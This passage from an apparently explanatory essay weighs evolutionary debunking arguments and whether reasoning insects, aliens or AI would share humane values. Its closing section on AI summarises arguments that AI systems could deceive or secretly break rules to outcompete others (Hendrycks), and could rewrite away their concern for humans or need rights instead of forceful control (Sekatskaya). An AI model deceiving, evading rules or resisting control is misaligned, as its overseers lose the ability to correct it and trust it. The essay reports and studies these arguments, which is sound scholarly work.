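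Sidgwick also compared ethics with mathematics. He thought that some moral principles are self-evident, and that how we came to grasp them matters no more to ethics than how we came to perceive space matters to geometry. If distrust of our evolved faculties were a reason to give up ethics, he argued, it would be a reason to give up mathematics too. Lillehammer replies that beliefs about simple arithmetic would probably have been the same under many different evolutionary histories, because animals need them to find their way in the world, whereas moral beliefs could easily have been very different.

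For Wilson's termites, the argument fails at the second step. A termite who thinks the healthy should eat the sick may sincerely want others to eat her when she falls ill, and she would then be asking nothing of them that she would not accept herself. Sidgwick noticed this weakness in the golden rule, which allows people who wish themselves harm to harm others. In *Lasius* ants, a fatally infected pupa gives off a smell that leads workers to kill it. If these ants could reason, they might well endorse the practice whether they were the workers or the infected pupa.

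Singer needs a stronger principle than consistency to protect the sick termite. He appeals to something like Sidgwick's axioms, including the axiom that the good of any one individual matters no more, from the point of view of the universe, than the good of any other. This axiom would also protect the drones, if a longer life is good for a drone.

Lillehammer doubts that such axioms can do so much. They do not specify what an individual's good consists of, and people disagree about that. With termites, it is not even obvious what counts as an individual. A termite philosopher could accept the axiom but apply it to colonies, and think of a single worker much as we think of a skin cell. Sidgwick also held that everyone ought to aim at their own good, and he admitted that reason could not settle conflicts between that and the general good. He thought the choice would have to depend on non-rational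 impulses, which are likely to be where bees and humans differ most.

Human history offers Singer some support, because many people have come to care about distant strangers and other species. But this concern often stops when it requires sacrifice. Wilson observed that people distribute their concern more evenly among distant generations than among their contemporaries, and that they wish their descendants health and freedom, but not if that means giving up their own. This history also covers only one species, which had some sympathy to begin with. People may have learned through argument where to direct that sympathy, but argument may be unable to create it in a creature that has none.

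### Street on evolved starting points

The philosopher Sharon Street argues that we cannot reason our way free of evolved values, because we have to use them whenever we reason about what to value. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, relies on these premises:

1. Natural selection gave our ancestors unreflective tendencies to experience certain actions as called for, such as feeding their young or returning a favour.
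2. These tendencies had a major influence on what people came to judge right once they could reflect.
3. Nobody can examine all their values from the outside, because reflection always tests some values against others.

So the values we endorse after reflection still depend on the tendencies we started with. Street illustrates this by imagining that humans had evolved differently. If we had evolved like lions, men would often feel that circumstances demanded killing other men's children, and the mothers would not hold it against them. If we had evolved like social insects, we might value our own survival only as far as it was useful to the community. Street expects that our considered moral judgements would have differed accordingly.

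An opponent can compare our values to a boat on its way to Bermuda. Wind and tides push the boat off course, but the crew can correct for them with a compass, and perhaps reason corrects our values in the same way. Street replies that we have no independent compass, since any value we use to correct another has the same evolutionary origin. Wilson had made much the same point, arguing that we have to choose our future values from among the brain's innate motives and can only use other innate motives to choose.

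Street argues that if moral facts exist whatever anyone values, and natural selection had nothing to do with them, it would be a striking coincidence if selection had led us to them. Parents who felt that they ought to feed their children left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was true. Street thinks this is a simpler explanation than that our ancestors survived better because they could perceive moral truths. She therefore prefers the view that what is valuable depends on what valuing creatures care about. On that view, a reasoning bee who kills her brothers need not be making a mistake. Someone who believes in independent moral facts can say that the bee is mistaken, but her brothers would be no safer unless she could discover the mistake.

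Street's premises do not rule out convergence. Reflection can correct errors of fact, and it can develop a weak feeling into a firm principle. A worker bee capable of reasoning, devoted to her colony but slightly troubled when her brothers struggle, might conclude that cruelty is wrong. She might instead conclude that her discomfort is a weakness, and train herself to ignore it, as a surgeon does. Consistency alone does not favour either conclusion. Her conclusion will depend on her other values, and a bee who values the colony above everything else seems more likely to ignore the discomfort.

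Different species may also start with similar values. Street lists judgements that are widespread among humans, including that we have reason to promote our own survival, help our families and repay those who help us, and thinks chimpanzees have simpler versions of these tendencies. The list also includes the judgement that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. Two species could both keep that value after careful reflection and still fight each other, just as rival ant colonies fight despite having the same dispositions.

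### Doubts about reasoning insects and evolved values

One reply to Street is that creatures with such values could never have become reflective. The philosopher Erik Wielenberg has suggested that reasoning social insects may be impossible. Wilson's single-route hypothesis, if true, would explain why. Another possible reason is that workers with nothing to gain by breeding would have little use for arguments about duty.

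These considerations make civilised termites less likely but do not rule them out. Some mole-rats are eusocial, so even a mammal can have a society organised rather like an insect's. Even if insects were excluded, a reasoning species could descend from animals like Street's lions or the dolphins of Shark Bay and meet all of Wilson's conditions for civilisation. It might start with strong friendships and good memories for favours, but also with a strong feeling that males are entitled to control females or kill a rival's young.

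In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, Levy and Levy instead question how much evolution has shaped human values. They report that most scientists and philosophers who study the matter think culture is the main influence on the content of moral norms. Attitudes to slavery, the position of women and gay rights have changed within centuries or even decades, much too fast for genetic evolution to explain.

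They also suspect Street of choosing convenient examples. Many people believe that racism is deplorable, that men and women deserve equal treatment, or that eating meat is wrong, and it is hard to see how these beliefs would help anyone leave more descendants. Other beliefs, such as that killing one's stepchildren is permissible, might well help, but few people hold them.

Street answers that culture and reflection have changed what people do with an evolved core of tendencies. Levy and Levy find little sign of such a core. Nearly all societies prohibit incest, but they differ greatly over which relatives the rule covers, and some researchers now doubt the childhood mechanism that Ruse and Wilson relied on. Societies also differ over whom their members may harm. Some allow harm only to outsiders, while others also allow it to women or disabled people within the group. The theory of kin selection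 gives Street little support, because it predicts conflict within families as well as kindness. It also explains behaviour, whereas Street needs to explain what people believe.

These are good reasons to doubt that natural selection fixed the details of human morality, but they give little reason to expect convergence. If culture can make societies of one species differ so much, two species with different bodies and instincts could presumably differ even more. Rapid moral change could also go in any direction.

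Levy and Levy mention one norm that intelligent agents might reach independently, a rule against harming others indiscriminately. They call it a possible "good trick", an obvious solution to a recurring problem that people could think of without a special instinct, like covering one's head in strong sun. This may be the most plausible candidate for a moral rule that all reasoning societies share, but it protects very little, because each society can decide which harm counts as indiscriminate. Wilson's termites could accept it, since they eat only certain members on certain occasions.

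### Minds that nobody has observed

We cannot say with confidence what a reasoning bee would value, and we know even less about intelligent life elsewhere. In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, the biologist Anna Dornhaus draws on the evolution of cognition on Earth to argue that learning and problem-solving are probably common wherever complex life exists, but that humanlike intelligence is probably rare.

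Learning has evolved in many lineages because it is often useful, but it also has drawbacks. A bee that feeds on a single species of cactus does well with an inborn ability to find that flower and wastes no time on others. A bumblebee visits many kinds of flower and has to learn how to handle them, which takes time but lets her species live in more places. Such trade-offs often explain why one animal learns more than another, but biologists have no comparable explanation for human intelligence, which appeared only once, after more than 99.99 per cent of the Earth's history had passed.

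Humanlike intelligence is known to have evolved only once, so its probability is hard to estimate. The success rate is about one in ten million if each living species counts as a separate chance, but 100 per cent if the whole planet counts as one. We would also not be discussing the question if nothing like us had evolved here. Predictions about alien ethics face the same problem, because humans are the only known species that argues about right and wrong. We therefore cannot separate the effects of reasoning from those of being a primate with a long childhood.

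Dornhaus thinks the most plausible explanation of human intelligence is sexual selection, in which a trait spreads because it attracts mates, as the peacock's tail did. This is speculative, and Dornhaus favours it largely because the alternatives do not explain why humans are unique. If it is right, high intelligence can evolve without the demands of cooperation, and we have less reason to expect intelligent aliens to be cooperative.

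Dornhaus emphasises that intelligence, whatever its origin, helps an animal reach its goals but doesn't determine what those goals are. Some microbes and insects are highly altruistic, and some fairly intelligent animals live alone. However, Dornhaus expects aliens to share some broad goals with life on Earth, because they too would have evolved. They would care about reproducing, and about gathering and defending resources.

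The claim about reproduction seems too simple, since people who use contraception do not aim to have as many children as possible. Evolution produces motives that led to reproduction in the past, and an intelligent species may satisfy them without reproducing. The claim about resources is more worrying, because if aliens wanted the same land or energy as we do, that would be a reason for conflict. Dornhaus also expects altruism towards non-relatives to be rare on other planets, as it is on Earth.

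Social structures may be easier to predict than motives. Powell finds many-against-one enforcement in both insects and humans. Any group whose members can gain at the others' expense has a use for it, so we can reasonably expect it elsewhere. But insect and human rules differ so much in content that we could not infer that an unknown society's rules protected its weaker members, let alone visitors.

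The power to leave or retaliate should matter elsewhere too, because its effects depend on payoffs, not ancestry. Reasoning might help an alien notice benefits of peace that a less intelligent animal would miss, but it might equally help the alien notice when it no longer needed our cooperation.

### Artificial minds

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) applies these arguments to AI. It divides human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of culture. It describes seven emotional systems that mammals share, including care, play, grief and rage, and suggests that an AI could start with a rough model of these and refine it by observing people. If Sarma and Hay are right, intelligence alone would not be enough to produce humanlike values. The dolphins of Shark Bay show that a mammalian starting point would not be enough either.

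Sekatskaya thinks that AI systems could keep or discover human-friendly values by themselves, but only if cooperation continued to benefit them and they regarded the values as their own. Sekatskaya argues that this will not happen while people control them by force, and that they would need legal rights. An AI that can rewrite itself could still delete its concern for humans. Sekatskaya compares this to taking a pill that would stop us caring about babies, which people who care about them would refuse. A reasoning bee might likewise refuse a pill that made her pity drones, so the comparison is a good reason to expect a mind to keep its values, whatever they are.

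*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues the contrary, that competing companies and armies will copy the AI systems that serve them best, and that a system willing to deceive or secretly break rules will often outperform one that is not. Hendrycks accepts that evolution can produce cooperation, as in ants, but argues that AI development does not meet the conditions for it. The argument depends on the strength of competitive pressure, which Hendrycks thinks careful design and institutions that encourage cooperation could counteract.

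AI also differs from the animals in this report in how it acquires whatever values it has. Language models learn from human text, including our arguments about right and wrong, whereas bees and ravens evolved their dispositions without it. If a language model shows humanlike values, it may have learned them from us, so it would not be an independent case of convergence.
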